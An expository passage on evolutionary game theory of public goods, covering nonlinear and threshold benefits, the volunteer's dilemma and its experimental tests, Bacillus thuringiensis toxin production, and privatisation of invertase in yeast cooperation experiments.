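### How common are linear benefits?

Archetti and Scheuring argue that most public goods in biology have nonlinear benefits. The effect of an enzyme usually levels off as its concentration rises, so each further producer adds less. If an enzyme has several active sites that make one another more effective, the benefit curve can be S-shaped. When a chemical signal sets off a chain of enzymes, each activating the next, the response can be almost on–off. They also cite studies of nonlinear benefits in group hunting and cooperative nesting.

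Archetti and Scheuring then describe a general S-shaped benefit curve with two adjustable numbers, one that sets where the curve is steepest and one that sets how steep it is. The many-player prisoner's dilemma is the special case at very low steepness, where the curve becomes a straight line. At very high steepness the curve becomes a single step. Changing the steepness moves the mixed equilibria only slightly unless the curve is nearly straight. They conclude that cooperators and defectors can coexist without relatedness, repeated meetings or any other form of assortment, unless the cost of contributing is very high.

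When returns only diminish, cooperators and defectors can coexist only if a lone contributor gets back more than its cost, which may be rare for one cell among thousands. In a group of five with r = 3 and ω = 0.5, a contributor gets back at most 0.6 of its cost, and less if anyone else contributes, so defection is even more attractive than in the linear game with the same r. An S-shaped benefit doesn't require a lone contributor to gain, but cooperators must already be common enough to pass the unstable equilibrium. Curved benefits are therefore often better at explaining how cooperation persists than how it begins.

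The amount of curvature also matters. With ω = 0.5, groups of five support a stable mixture for any r between 5 and 80. With ω = 0.95, they do so only for r between 5 and about 6.1. A real benefit may be curved, but too slightly for coexistence to be likely.

The argument also requires contributors to share in the benefit, so one of Archetti and Scheuring's own examples fits it poorly. Some *Salmonella* cells burst and die in releasing toxins that help the surviving cells. Ackermann and colleagues concluded in 2008 that this behaviour could persist only if the population was divided into groups with different shares of cooperators. Archetti and Scheuring reply that diminishing returns make coexistence possible without such groups. But a dead cell gets nothing from its own contribution, so its gain from switching is negative however many others contribute and whatever the shape of the benefit.

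### Returns that vary and populations that are finite

Recent work often expresses the same curvature through the multiplication factor r. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, let the factor change in equal steps from r₁, when one member contributes, to r_N, when all do. Each further contribution then brings its maker a fixed amount more or less than the last, instead of a fixed multiple. The mixed equilibrium is at

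x* = (N − r₁)/(2(r_N − r₁)).

If the multiplication factor in a group of five falls steadily from 7 with one contributor to 4 with five, a player's own contribution returns to it 1.4 times the amount it put in when no one else contributes, but only 0.2 times when everyone else does. The population then settles at 33% cooperators. If the factor instead rises from 4 to 7, cooperation spreads when more than 17% of the population cooperates and dies out when less than 17% does.

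These results are for very large populations. In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually eliminates one of the types. Wang and colleagues added rare mutations and let the factor depend in any way on the number of contributors. They found that, under weak selection, only the factor's value at full cooperation, r_N, affects which type is more common in the long run. Cooperators are more common only if r_N is above the threshold for r in the linear game, N(Z−1)/(Z−N), where Z is the size of the population.

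This result differs from those for infinite populations, where the whole list of gains matters, because it answers a different question. When mutations are rare enough, the population nearly always consists of a single type, and occasionally the descendants of one mutant replace it. For cooperators to take over, their number must pass through every value from 1 to Z−1. The balance between takeovers by cooperators and by defectors depends on the sum of W_C − W_D over all these values.

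Most of the benefits cancel out in this sum. Across all possible numbers of cooperators in the population, a cooperator and a defector are equally likely to be in a group with exactly three contributors out of five, and both receive the same benefit there. The same is true of groups with one, two or four contributors. Only a cooperator can be in a group with five, so only the return at full cooperation remains to offset the cost.

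The infinite-population results depend on where the two lines on the payoff graph cross, while Wang and colleagues' result depends on the net area between them. In a large population, that area is the average of all the d(j), minus c. The d(j) add up to the benefit each member receives under full cooperation, whether early or late contributions supply most of it.

In the example with ω = 0.5 and r = 10, each member receives 3.875 under full cooperation, so r_N is 3.875. That is below the threshold of about 5.2 for groups of five in a population of 100, so defectors are more common in the long run. With the selection strength of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues used in many of their simulations, their formula gives 44% cooperators, while an infinite population would settle at 32%. Chance and mutation alone would give 50%, so the higher figure does not mean that conditions are better for cooperators.

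With ω = 1.5 and r = 2, r_N is 5.275, just above the threshold. Cooperators are slightly more common in the long run, even though in an infinite population they would need to start at more than 51% to spread. The cooperators' payoff advantage above this tipping point is large enough to outweigh the defectors' advantage below it.

Which result applies better depends on how long a mixture lasts. Hauert and McAvoy found that under strong selection, a stable mixture takes extremely long to lose one of its types. New mutants then arrive long before the population returns to a single type, even at mutation rates that would count as rare under weak selection. Selection also becomes effectively stronger as the population grows. The infinite-population results are therefore more useful for a large bacterial culture in which contributing noticeably slows growth. Wang and colleagues' result suits small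 populations in which payoffs have little influence on who copies whom.

### When cooperation changes the returns

Cooperation may also affect the size of later groups. Archetti and Scheuring describe a model in which cooperators and defectors can coexist even when benefits are linear. When defectors are common, the population becomes sparse and groups shrink, so r/N rises above 1 on average and cooperators recover. The population then grows denser, groups become larger, and defectors regain the advantage.

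Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, combined feedback with the ω model. Each group plays a game with diminishing returns (ω = 1 − δ) with probability p, and otherwise one with increasing returns (ω = 1 + δ). A central authority raises p when cooperators are common and lowers it when they are rare, according to

dp/dt = εp(1−p)[θx − (1−x)].

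Here ε is the speed of the feedback, and p stops changing when the fraction of cooperators is 1/(1+θ). With θ = 2, this fraction is one third.

In groups of five with r = 6 and δ = 0.8, the population would settle at about 6% cooperators if returns always diminished. With the feedback, such a low share leads to more games with increasing returns, and cooperation spreads. Once more than a third of the population cooperates, games with diminishing returns become more frequent, and eventually cooperation declines again. This cycle repeats indefinitely. With r = 7 and δ = 0.5, the swings die away and the population settles at one third cooperators, about twice the 16% it would reach with diminishing returns alone.

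In Jiang and colleagues' model, the speed of the feedback affects the size of the cycles but not whether they persist. When r is below N, increasing returns alone could make full cooperation stable, but the authority responds to widespread cooperation by making returns diminish, and the population ends with no cooperators. The cycles and this collapse both depend on the assumption that widespread cooperation brings diminishing returns, which Jiang and colleagues do not test against data.

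## Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

Some goods are produced only when enough people contribute. A boat that needs four rowers stays on the beach with three, and a fifth rower adds little. In a threshold game, each of the N members of a group receives a benefit b if at least k of them contribute, and nothing otherwise. Contributors lose c in either case. The benefit to each member does not shrink as the group grows.

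A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 others contribute. It is then *pivotal*, and the contributor gains b − c. If fewer others contribute, the good fails to appear anyway, and if more do, it would have appeared anyway, so the contributor simply loses c. The average gain from switching to cooperation is therefore b times the probability of being pivotal, minus c. In a mixed equilibrium this gain is zero, so

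probability of being pivotal = c/b.

When a fraction x of a large population cooperates and groups form at random, the probability is

C(N−1, k−1) x^(k−1) (1−x)^(N−k),

where C(N−1, k−1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 contributors from the other N − 1 members.

The sign rule of Peña and colleagues gives the possible outcomes without further calculation, provided that c is less than b:

| Contributors needed | Signs of the gains, from no other contributors to N − 1 | Outcome |
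|---|---|---|
| One (k = 1) | + − − … − | One stable mixture |
| Some but not all | − … + … − | All-defection is stable; a stable mixture may exist above a tipping point |
| Everyone (k = N) | − − … − + | All-defection and all-cooperation are both stable |

### When one volunteer is enough

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed the case where one contributor is enough (k = 1). Each member would rather someone else contributed, but would rather contribute than go without the good, so no strategy is dominant. With two players, this is a version of the snowdrift game.

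A volunteer is pivotal only if none of the other N − 1 members volunteers, which happens with probability (1−x)^(N−1). Setting this equal to c/b gives

x* = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that nobody in the group acts is (1−x*)^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). With c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| Group size | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a given member volunteers** | 80% | 55% | 33% | 16% | 1.6% |
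| **Chance that nobody volunteers** | 4% | 9% | 13% | 17% | 20% |

As expected, each member volunteers less often in a larger group. More surprisingly, the second row shows that help becomes less likely as the number of potential helpers grows. In equilibrium, the probability that none of the *other* members volunteers must be exactly 20% for each member, whatever the group's size. If it were higher, the member would do better by volunteering, and if it were lower, by waiting. The whole group fails less often than this because the remaining member may also volunteer. In a pair, that member volunteers 80% of the time, which cuts the failure rate to 4%. In a group of 100, that member hardly ever does. The failure rate therefore rises towards c/b as groups grow, but never exceeds it.

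Each member earns b − c on average, whatever the group's size, which is no more than a person could secure by always volunteering. If the members could appoint one volunteer, they would average b − c/N. That arrangement is also a Nash equilibrium, but the members need some way to decide whose turn it is. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, found that larger groups remain less likely to produce the good even when their members are close relatives.

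### Do larger groups of people fail more often?

Diekmann linked the game to "diffusion of responsibility", a term from the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. Their research followed the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese, which almost 40 neighbours were said to have watched without calling the police. Later investigation found no evidence of so many passive witnesses. In a 1968 experiment, Darley and Latané had an assistant fake a seizure and recorded whether the subject reported it. Subjects were less likely to report it when more bystanders seemed to be present. But Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, points out that each group contained only one real subject, so the experiment did not directly measure how often whole groups would fail to help.

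Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested both predictions with groups of 2 to 12 people who played the game 20 times for money. The cost was a quarter of the benefit. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts, but groups with no volunteer became rarer. *Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, a re-analysis of the same data, gives volunteering rates from a fitted model. If every member volunteers independently at the fitted rate, the chance that nobody does so follows:

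| Group size | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteering, in equilibrium** | 75% | 50% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| **Volunteering, fitted to the data** | 67% | 50% | 31% | 24% | 20% |
| **Nobody volunteers, in equilibrium** | 6% | 13% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| **Nobody volunteers, at the fitted rates** | 11% | 13% | 11% | 9% | 7% |

The fitted model allows for noisy choice, meaning that people usually pick the option with the higher expected payoff but sometimes pick the other, especially when the difference is small. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, had already worked out the theory for volunteer's dilemmas and other threshold games. Noise pulls the rate of volunteering towards 50%. In a large group the equilibrium rate without noise is close to zero, so noise raises it, and a small rise is enough to change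 the result for the group. If each of 100 people volunteers 5% of the time, the chance that nobody volunteers is 0.6%.

Kopányi-Peuker's own experiment included much larger groups. Each of 648 people decided once whether to volunteer, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of either 5 or 8. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. For groups of 15, the equilibrium predicts that about 52% and 21% will have a volunteer, but all 12 groups had at least one. So did the four larger groups, of 39 and about 100 people. About a fifth of the people in the largest low-cost group volunteered, compared with a predicted rate of less than 1%. Despite the cost of the extra volunteers, the group earned 90% of what it could have earned with just one.

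Individuals do not always volunteer less in larger groups. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate comments for hate speech. They then offered every member of a team a bonus of 0.90 euros if at least one would rate another batch. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. The workers still cared about the cost and the reward. When each worker's pay depended only on their own choice, 68% did the extra batch for the bonus and 27% did it for nothing.

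Part of the explanation is that workers overestimated their chance of being pivotal. In teams of 30 and 300, another volunteer was practically certain, but workers put the probability at about 70% on average. Workers who thought another volunteer was more likely were more willing to volunteer themselves, the opposite of the prediction. In a further experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that the extra ratings had no use beyond the bonus. Group size then had a significant effect, which suggests that people calculate more when only money is at stake.

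The equilibrium therefore predicts poorly whether a large group will find its one volunteer. It better explains why individuals hold back, at least in games played only for money. Delay can still be a problem. In a 2017 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% succeeded, but two-thirds of those did so only in the last moments.

### When two or more must act

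Suppose that a good needs two contributors in a group of three. A member is pivotal when exactly one of the other two contributes, which has a probability of 2x(1−x). Setting this equal to c/b and solving for x gives

x = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2c/b).

With b = 10 and c = 3, a member who switches to cooperation gains 7 if exactly one of the others contributes and loses 3 if neither or both do. The smaller solution, 18%, is a tipping point, and the larger one, 82%, is a stable mixture. Below 18%, contributors are usually alone and lose their 3. Above 82%, both of the others contribute too often, which makes a third contribution unnecessary. At the stable mixture, 91% of groups get the good and members earn 6.7 on average, slightly less than the 7 they would earn if all contributed. If exactly two members contributed in every group, the average would rise to 8.

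As the cost rises slowly, the tipping point and the stable mixture move closer together. They are at 28% and 72% cooperators when c/b = 0.4, and they meet at 50% when c/b = 0.5. The chance of being pivotal cannot exceed one half in this game, so when c/b is above 0.5, defectors do better at every mixture and cooperation collapses. If c/b then falls back to 0.3, a stable mixture with 82% cooperators becomes possible again, but cooperation stays at zero because cooperators would have to exceed 18% of the population before they could spread.

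This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*, and Archetti and Scheuring show it in a diagram of the same three-player game. It means that lowering the cost of cooperation may not revive it. Even at c/b = 0.1, cooperation recovers only if more than 5% of the population still cooperates. A brief rise in cost does no lasting damage, however, if c/b returns to 0.3 while more than 18% of the population still cooperates. When one volunteer is enough, cooperation can recover from any level as long as c is below b, because a lone volunteer among defectors gains.

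Refunding contributions when the target is missed, as some fundraising campaigns do, also removes the trap. A member who contributes alone then loses nothing, so the three gains become 0, +7 and −3. Peña and colleagues show that such games have a single stable mixture whenever the threshold is below N. With these numbers, the mixture is again about 82% cooperators, but the group can now reach it from any starting share of cooperators above zero.

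Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, found that when the number of contributors needed is fixed at two or more, the stable mixture gets worse as the group grows, with declines in each member's chance of contributing, the average payoff and the chance of success. Adding a single member can even end cooperation. If the good needs six contributors and c/b is 0.2, groups of 22 can sustain a mixture in which they succeed nearly half the time. In groups of 23, the chance of being pivotal is below 0.2 at every mixture, so only universal defection is stable. If c/b were below about 0.175, some cooperation could survive in groups of any size.

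These results support Olson's claim about large groups, but they depend on members being identical and all knowing the costs and benefits. Nöldeke and Peña cite a model of the volunteer's dilemma in which individuals know only their own costs and benefits. In that model, average payoffs rise with group size, while the chance of success may rise or fall.

The number of contributors needed may also grow with the group. An organisation's computers might be safe as long as no more than two employees ignore the security rules, whether it employs 20 people or 200. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, found that in such cases the stable share of cooperators rises towards 100% as the group grows. The tipping point also rises towards 100%, so a large group can sustain cooperation but has almost no chance of starting it.

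If everyone is needed, as with Hume's two neighbours and their meadow, full cooperation replaces the stable mixture. Nobody can free-ride, because a single defector deprives everyone of the good, including the defector. A member's contribution makes a difference only if all the others contribute, so the tipping point is (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). With c/b = 0.2, it is 20% in pairs, 84% in groups of ten and 98% in groups of 100. Full cooperation is also vulnerable to mistakes. If each of 100 members accidentally fails to contribute 1% of the time, the group goes without the good 63% of the time.

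### Gradual and uncertain thresholds

Few real benefits jump from nothing to everything at an exact number. Archetti and Scheuring's S-shaped curve, which runs from the straight line of the linear game to the single step of the threshold game, shows how much this matters. With i contributors, each member receives

b[α(i) − α(0)]/[α(N) − α(0)], where α(i) = 1/(1 + exp[s(m − i)]).

The curve is steepest at m contributors, and s sets how steep it is there. For a group of three with m = 1.5 and c/b = 0.4, the results are:

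| Steepness, s | Benefit from the first or third contribution | Benefit from the second | Tipping point | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (straight line) | 0.33b | 0.33b | None | None |
| 1 | 0.31b | 0.39b | None | None |
| 3 | 0.18b | 0.65b | 39% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.08b | 0.85b | 30% | 70% |
| Very large (step) | 0 | b | 28% | 72% |

In the first two rows, defection takes over. At s = 5 the outcome is close to that of a sharp threshold, but cooperation disappears somewhere between s = 3 and s = 1.

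Uncertainty about the threshold can have the same effect as a gradual threshold. A contribution is pivotal only if the threshold is exactly one more than the number of other contributors, so when j others contribute, the average benefit from contributing is b times the probability that the threshold is j + 1. If the three members of a group think thresholds of one, two and three are equally likely, each contribution brings its maker b/3 on average, however many others contribute, and the threshold game becomes the linear game.

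Whether an uncertain threshold helps cooperation depends on the cost of contributing. At c/b = 0.4, a known threshold of two can sustain 72% cooperation, while the uncertain threshold leads to universal defection. At c/b = 0.3, cooperation under the known threshold settles at 82% if it starts above 18% and collapses if it starts below, while under the uncertain threshold everyone gains by contributing. This calculation assumes that people care only about average payoffs. In a 2018 experiment that Kopányi-Peuker summarises, Hillenbrand and Winter made the number of players uncertain instead of the threshold. One volunteer was enough to provide the good, and people again volunteered more often than in equilibrium.

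The prediction that larger groups fail more often can also be wrong when individual effort has gradual returns. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) models people who choose how much effort to put into finding information that their contacts can use. If the chance of finding it rises smoothly with effort, instead of jumping to certainty at a fixed level of effort, adding people may either raise or lower the chance that anyone succeeds.

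### Bacteria that need enough toxin to invade

The bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* infects insects. After an insect eats its spores, crystals of a protein called Cry toxin make holes in the gut wall, and the bacteria invade the body through them. The toxin can make up to 35% of a cell's dry mass. Non-producers, or cheats, can enter through the same holes, and they form about 30% more spores on average, according to a 2015 study by Deng and colleagues. Once the bacteria are inside, more toxin brings no further benefit.

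Patel, Raymond and colleagues (2019) built two mathematical models of this system in *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria*. In both, the chance of infection rises along an S-shaped curve with the total amount of toxin, and a cell's growth after infection falls in proportion to the toxin it has made. They used the first model to calculate the amount of toxin per cell that natural selection favours. When the cells in an insect are related, this amount is highest in groups of intermediate size. In small groups, each cell's toxin helps bring the total up to the steep part of the curve, and in large groups each cell can make less while the total remains high.

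The second model compares cells that make a fixed amount of toxin with cheats that make none. Their relative fitness depends on how common cheats are and on how many spores an insect eats. With the values that Patel and colleagues used in their graphs, the formula gives these differences between a cheat's fitness and a producer's:

| Spores eaten by each insect | When cheats are rare | When nearly all cells are cheats |
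|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% lower | 3% lower |
| 10 | 2% higher | 3% lower |
| 20 | 9% higher | 3% lower |

Cheats do worse as they become common, because more of them end up in groups with too little toxin. Rare cheats do better in larger groups, which are more likely to contain enough producers. Their advantage approaches 13% in very large groups, where infection is certain and the two types differ only in the burden of making the toxin. Producers therefore take over when each insect eats five spores, while the two types coexist when each insect eats 10 or 20.

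Patel and colleagues call this a volunteer's dilemma, but the threshold in their model is far from sharp. With the values in their graphs, even a group without toxin has a 12% chance of infecting its host. A single producer among cheats raises that chance by about a sixth, which outweighs its loss of about 11% in growth, so producers can spread when rare. If infection required several producers and was impossible without them, making toxin would put a lone producer at a disadvantage, and the population could remain without toxin.

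Patel and colleagues report that field experiments by Raymond and colleagues in 2012 found that cheats had higher relative fitness when they were rarer and when bacteria were denser. Producers and non-producers also coexist in nature. *Bacillus thuringiensis and insects* (2026), a review, attributes the survival of the costly toxin to this balance, helped by soil reservoirs from which new populations of a single type can start. In *Selecting for infectivity across metapopulations can increase virulence in the social microbe* (2023), researchers let bacteria evolve and then made them compete with a marked strain derived from their ancestor. Mutants with fewer toxin genes competed better, but it took a higher dose of them to kill insects.

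There is also direct evidence that the toxin's benefit is shared, since high doses disintegrate the gut wall and readily let microbes in, according to *Optimal Response to Quorum-Sensing Signals Varies in Different Host Environments* (2020). None of these findings establishes how sharp the threshold is, because smoothly diminishing returns would also give cheats an advantage when they are rare and when groups are large. Measuring whether toxin production per cell peaks at intermediate group sizes would be a more specific test, because that prediction depends on returns increasing over part of the curve.

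## The part of the benefit that producers keep

In the games described so far, a producer gets the same share of the benefit as everyone else in its group. Many producers in nature get more because they reach it first. A cell that digests food at its own surface, for example, can absorb some of the products before the rest drift away. The retained share, ε, is the fraction of the benefit that a producer captures before others can use it. Biologists call a good with a retained share "partially privatised".

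Suppose a contribution costs c and produces rc. The contributor keeps εrc, and all N members, including the contributor, split the rest equally. The contributor's return per unit paid is then

r[ε + (1−ε)/N].

In the group of five with c = 1 and r = 3, a contributor that retains 20% of the benefit gets 0.6 from its retained share and 0.48 from the common pot. The total of 1.08 is more than c, so the contributor gains by contributing. With no retained share, it would get only 0.6. The retained share matters most in large groups. Among a million cells, an equal share of the pot is worth almost nothing, but a cell that retains 20% still gets back 0.6.

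In a well-shaken flask the whole population is one group, so defectors would win the linear game at any value of r. A retained share can change that. If each cooperator produces b and retains εb, both types draw equally on the common pot, and the difference between them is

W_C − W_D = εb − c.

Cooperators therefore take over if εb is greater than c. Lerch and colleagues derived the same condition from a model that tracks the nutrient itself. In that model, the type that can survive on the lowest level of nutrient wins. Successful producers become so numerous that they can leave less nutrient in their surroundings than defectors would. Lerch and colleagues also found that cells can continue to make a fully public good if they make a second good alongside it and keep enough of the second.

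### How 1% of the sugar can be enough

In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) applied the idea to baker's yeast. Yeast grows best on the simple sugars glucose and fructose. To get them from sucrose (table sugar), it makes the enzyme invertase, which splits it in the space between the cell's membrane and its outer wall. Most of the simple sugar then diffuses away, and any cell can take it up.

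In their model, each cell has 1 unit of sugar if the whole population cooperates. If a fraction x cooperates, every cell finds x(1−ε) in the common pool, and a cooperator has an extra ε of its own. If growth is proportional to sugar, the payoffs are

W_D = x(1−ε)

W_C = ε + x(1−ε) − c.

The difference is ε − c at every mixture, so cooperators take over if ε exceeds c and vanish if it is smaller.

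Real yeast grows only slightly faster when it has much more sugar. Gore and colleagues measured growth at different glucose concentrations and found that it rose roughly as the concentration to the power 0.15, so that doubling the sugar speeds up growth by only about 11%. The payoffs become

W_D = [x(1−ε)]^0.15

W_C = [ε + x(1−ε)]^0.15 − c.

Now let ε be 0.01. A lone cooperator among defectors has only the 1% of sugar that it retains, but 0.01^0.15 is 0.50, so this 1% gives it half of the maximum growth. When everyone else cooperates, the same 1% adds only 0.0015. Each type can therefore spread when rare over a wide range of costs, as in other games with diminishing returns. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the stable mixtures:

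| Cost, c | If growth is proportional to sugar | Cooperators, with the power 0.15 | Payoff to each cell, with the power 0.15 | Payoff if all cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Cooperators take over | 100% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.004 | Cooperators take over | 31% | 0.84 | 0.996 |
| 0.02 | Cooperators vanish | 4% | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | Cooperators vanish | 0.3% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | Cooperators vanish | 0% | 0 | 0.40 |

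The curve lets cooperators persist at costs up to 0.50, fifty times the limit in the linear case. It also prevents them from taking over at some low costs where they otherwise would, because extra sugar adds little benefit when sugar is plentiful.

### The yeast experiment

To test the model, Gore and colleagues mixed ordinary yeast with a strain that lacked *SUC2*, the gene for invertase. They grew the mixtures in shaken liquid containing sucrose and moved a small sample to fresh liquid every day. They estimated that a producer captures about 1% of the sugar it releases, based on how fast cells at low density split sucrose and took up sugar.

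As in the snowdrift game, cheats and cooperators each invaded cultures of the other and settled into a stable mixture. At the lowest cost of cooperation, the mixture settled at about 30% cooperators, whether it started with more or fewer.

Gore and colleagues then raised the cost of cooperating by limiting histidine, an amino acid that the cheats could make but the cooperators could not. The shortage slowed only the cooperators' growth, and the less histidine the liquid contained, the fewer cooperators remained. Any burden that falls only on cooperators counts as part of c, so c includes this handicap as well as the cost of making invertase.

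Adding glucose also reduced the share of cooperators, since cheats then depended less on them. The mixed culture grew less well even though it started with more food, which the simple model does not predict. If both types receive the same added glucose, the formula gives a mixture with the same total sugar in the common pool, and hence the same growth, as before, because the added glucose replaces what some of the cooperators used to supply. Timing probably explains the difference. The added glucose helps the cheats multiply from the start of the day, but when it runs out, fewer cooperators are left to split the sucrose.

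The model is also a poor guide to the exact share of cooperators. With ε at 1%, it gives 30% cooperators only if the cost is about 0.4% of the maximum growth. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (2010), MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues measured the cost in another strain. They grew yeast on scarce glucose, which makes cells produce invertase even without sucrose to split, and cheats grew about 4% faster. At that cost, the formula gives fewer than 2% cooperators. The formula assumes a constant sugar level, but in a real culture sugar is scarce early in the day, when cooperators have the advantage, and more plentiful later.

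Coexistence also depends on how poorly cheats grow on their own. Gore and colleagues' cheats could barely grow on sucrose alone. Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve*, used a strain that can also import sucrose whole and digest it inside the cell. Cheats of this strain outgrew producers over a day at every starting mixture tested, from about 1% to 90% producers. The model can account for this because a lone cooperator's retained 1% adds only 0.018 to its growth, instead of 0.50, when every cell has a private supply of sugar equal to 5% of the full amount.

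### Evolving to keep more

In the model, cooperators become much more common as they retain more of the sugar. With c at 0.02, they make up 4% of the population if they retain 1% of the sugar, 10% if they retain 2%, and 31% if they retain 5%. They take over if they retain more than about 13%.

Cheats can also benefit when cooperators keep more of the good they produce. When the retained share rises from 1% to 2%, each cooperator gives away slightly less, but the number of cooperators more than doubles, and so does the common pool. The payoff to every cell rises from 0.62 to 0.71.

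Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, may have observed this process. They started six cultures on sucrose with equal numbers of cooperators and cheats, and transferred 1% of each culture to fresh liquid every day. Cooperators fell to about 30% after the first day, then rose to about 70% in all six lines over some 200 generations. They did not rise steadily in control cultures on fructose or on a mixture of glucose and fructose, where cells don't need invertase. On glucose alone, cooperators increased slightly in two of the three lines.

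The evolved cooperators grew no faster than their ancestors when alone on sucrose, but in a one-day contest with the original cheats they ended at about 50% of the population instead of 30%. All six lines had duplicated stretches of DNA containing genes for sugar transporters, the proteins that carry glucose and fructose into the cell. Three lines had also duplicated *SUC2*. Raj and Saini infer that the evolved cells take up more of the sugar they release, which leaves less for cheats.

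The experiment did not measure the retained share directly, and biologists know little about what the duplicated transporters do. A draw in a one-day contest also does not explain why cooperators went on to reach 70%. Cooperators that evolved without cheats for 200 generations did about as well against the original cheats as those that had evolved alongside cheats, so the change was not a specific defence against them.

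Lindsay and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They began three mixed cultures with about 10% producers and followed them for about 100 generations. The producers fell to about 6% and then held steady. The surviving producers had evolved to make more invertase, which should have helped the cheats.

To find out why it did not, Lindsay and colleagues engineered a strain that overproduced invertase, which captured a larger share of the sugar it released. The higher sugar level around the cells had led them to make more of a transporter that works well at low concentrations. In yeast with only one type of sugar transporter, overproduction became a disadvantage. The extra sugar also removed much of the cheats' advantage in efficiency, because yeast uses sugar less efficiently when it takes it up quickly. At a very low sucrose concentration, where yeast hardly wastes sugar, overproducers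 did no better than ordinary producers.

Yeast cells can also keep more of their sugar by staying together. Koschwanez, Foster and Murray (2013), in *Improved use of a public good*, let yeast evolve in low concentrations of sucrose, where single cells struggle because much of their sugar escapes. Of 12 successful clones, 11 grew in clumps, in which the sugar that one cell loses can reach its neighbours. Ten made more invertase, 11 made more sugar transporters, and none had switched to importing sucrose whole.

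Complete privatisation can cause a population to decline. Lindsay, Pawlowska and Gudelj (2019), in *Privatization of public goods can cause population decline*, added yeast that digests all its sucrose internally to a stable mixture of producers and cheats. The private digesters took over because cheats could not exploit them. But they grew more slowly, and their population could shrink if it repeatedly lost most of its cells, as microbial populations often do.

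### Is keeping more a form of cooperation?

Raj and Saini describe the same change as both a spread of cooperation and a reduction in its extent. The number of cooperators rose, but each probably gave away a smaller share of what it made. So whether cooperation increased depends on whether we measure it by the number of cooperators, the share each gives away, or the total that reaches others.

Whether invertase production counts as cooperation is disputed. If the retained sugar alone gives a producer a net benefit, selection would favour invertase production even if no other cell benefited. It would then not meet West and Griffin's definition of cooperation, and would be closer to what Hauert calls by-product mutualism.

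Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, use yeast invertase as their main example of a misleading label. The replicator dynamics assume that types would grow equally fast without the game, but rare producers on sucrose grow faster than rare cheats because they keep 1% of the benefit. They show that such an advantage can turn an apparent prisoner's dilemma into coexistence. In one of their examples, cooperators survive if they would grow more than 25% faster than defectors without the game. In their view, the coexistence of producers and cheats seemed puzzling only because biologists had applied a theory that did not fit.

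This criticism is a bigger problem for the name "prisoner's dilemma" than for Gore and colleagues' model. Their formula includes the retained sugar in the payoff, which is why it predicts coexistence. But it leaves out the number of cells. Tarnita and Traulsen show that when types have different intrinsic growth rates and the population cannot grow without limit, calculating the fraction of cooperators also requires tracking the population's size.

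### Making the enzyme only when sugar is scarce

Ordinary yeast cells vary how much invertase they make. According to Raj and Saini, a small amount of glucose or fructose raises the activity of *SUC2* to about eight times its basic level, while a high level of glucose suppresses it. A cell surrounded by producers therefore makes less invertase and behaves much like a cheat.

In a snowdrift game, a cell surrounded by producers does best by not producing. A yeast cell cannot count the cooperators around it, but the glucose level roughly indicates how many there are. In the model with ε = 0.01 and c = 0.02, making invertase is the better choice only if the common pool holds less than about 4% of the sugar that full cooperation would supply. A cell that made invertase below this level and stopped above it would respond optimally to every mixture of cooperators and defectors. Gore and colleagues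 call this strategy "facultative cheating".

Keeping part of the benefit protects a cell from exploitation, but it does not ensure that the group produces enough. If every cell adjusted its output to maximize its own payoff, sugar would settle at about 5% of the full amount and each cell's payoff at about 0.63, compared with 0.98 if all produced fully.

Other organisms also adjust how much they contribute. Madgwick and Wolf (2020), in *Evolution of strategic cooperation*, cite female house mice that share a nest and spend more time on the joint litter when more of the young are their own. They suggest that such flexibility may explain why permanent cheats are rare in nature, since an individual that can free-ride when doing so benefits it has less to gain from never contributing.

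Producers can also vary the share they keep. *Conditional privatization of a public siderophore* (2018) models the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which releases an iron-scavenging molecule but keeps it for private use when environmental stress passes a certain level. This helps producers survive the stress and resist cheats.

### Stable mixtures that collapse under stress

Free-riding can threaten a whole population as well as its cooperators. In a simulation in *Plasticity facilitates sustainable growth in the commons* (2013), cheats quickly invaded a population of constant producers, and the population then shrank because too few cells still made the public good.

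Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied this link in yeast grown on sucrose. When cells are sparse, they cannot produce enough glucose to enrich their surroundings, so cooperators grow slowly on the little they retain and cheats grow even more slowly. Once cooperators are dense enough, glucose builds up and all the cells grow fast, but cheats grow fastest because they avoid the burden of making invertase.

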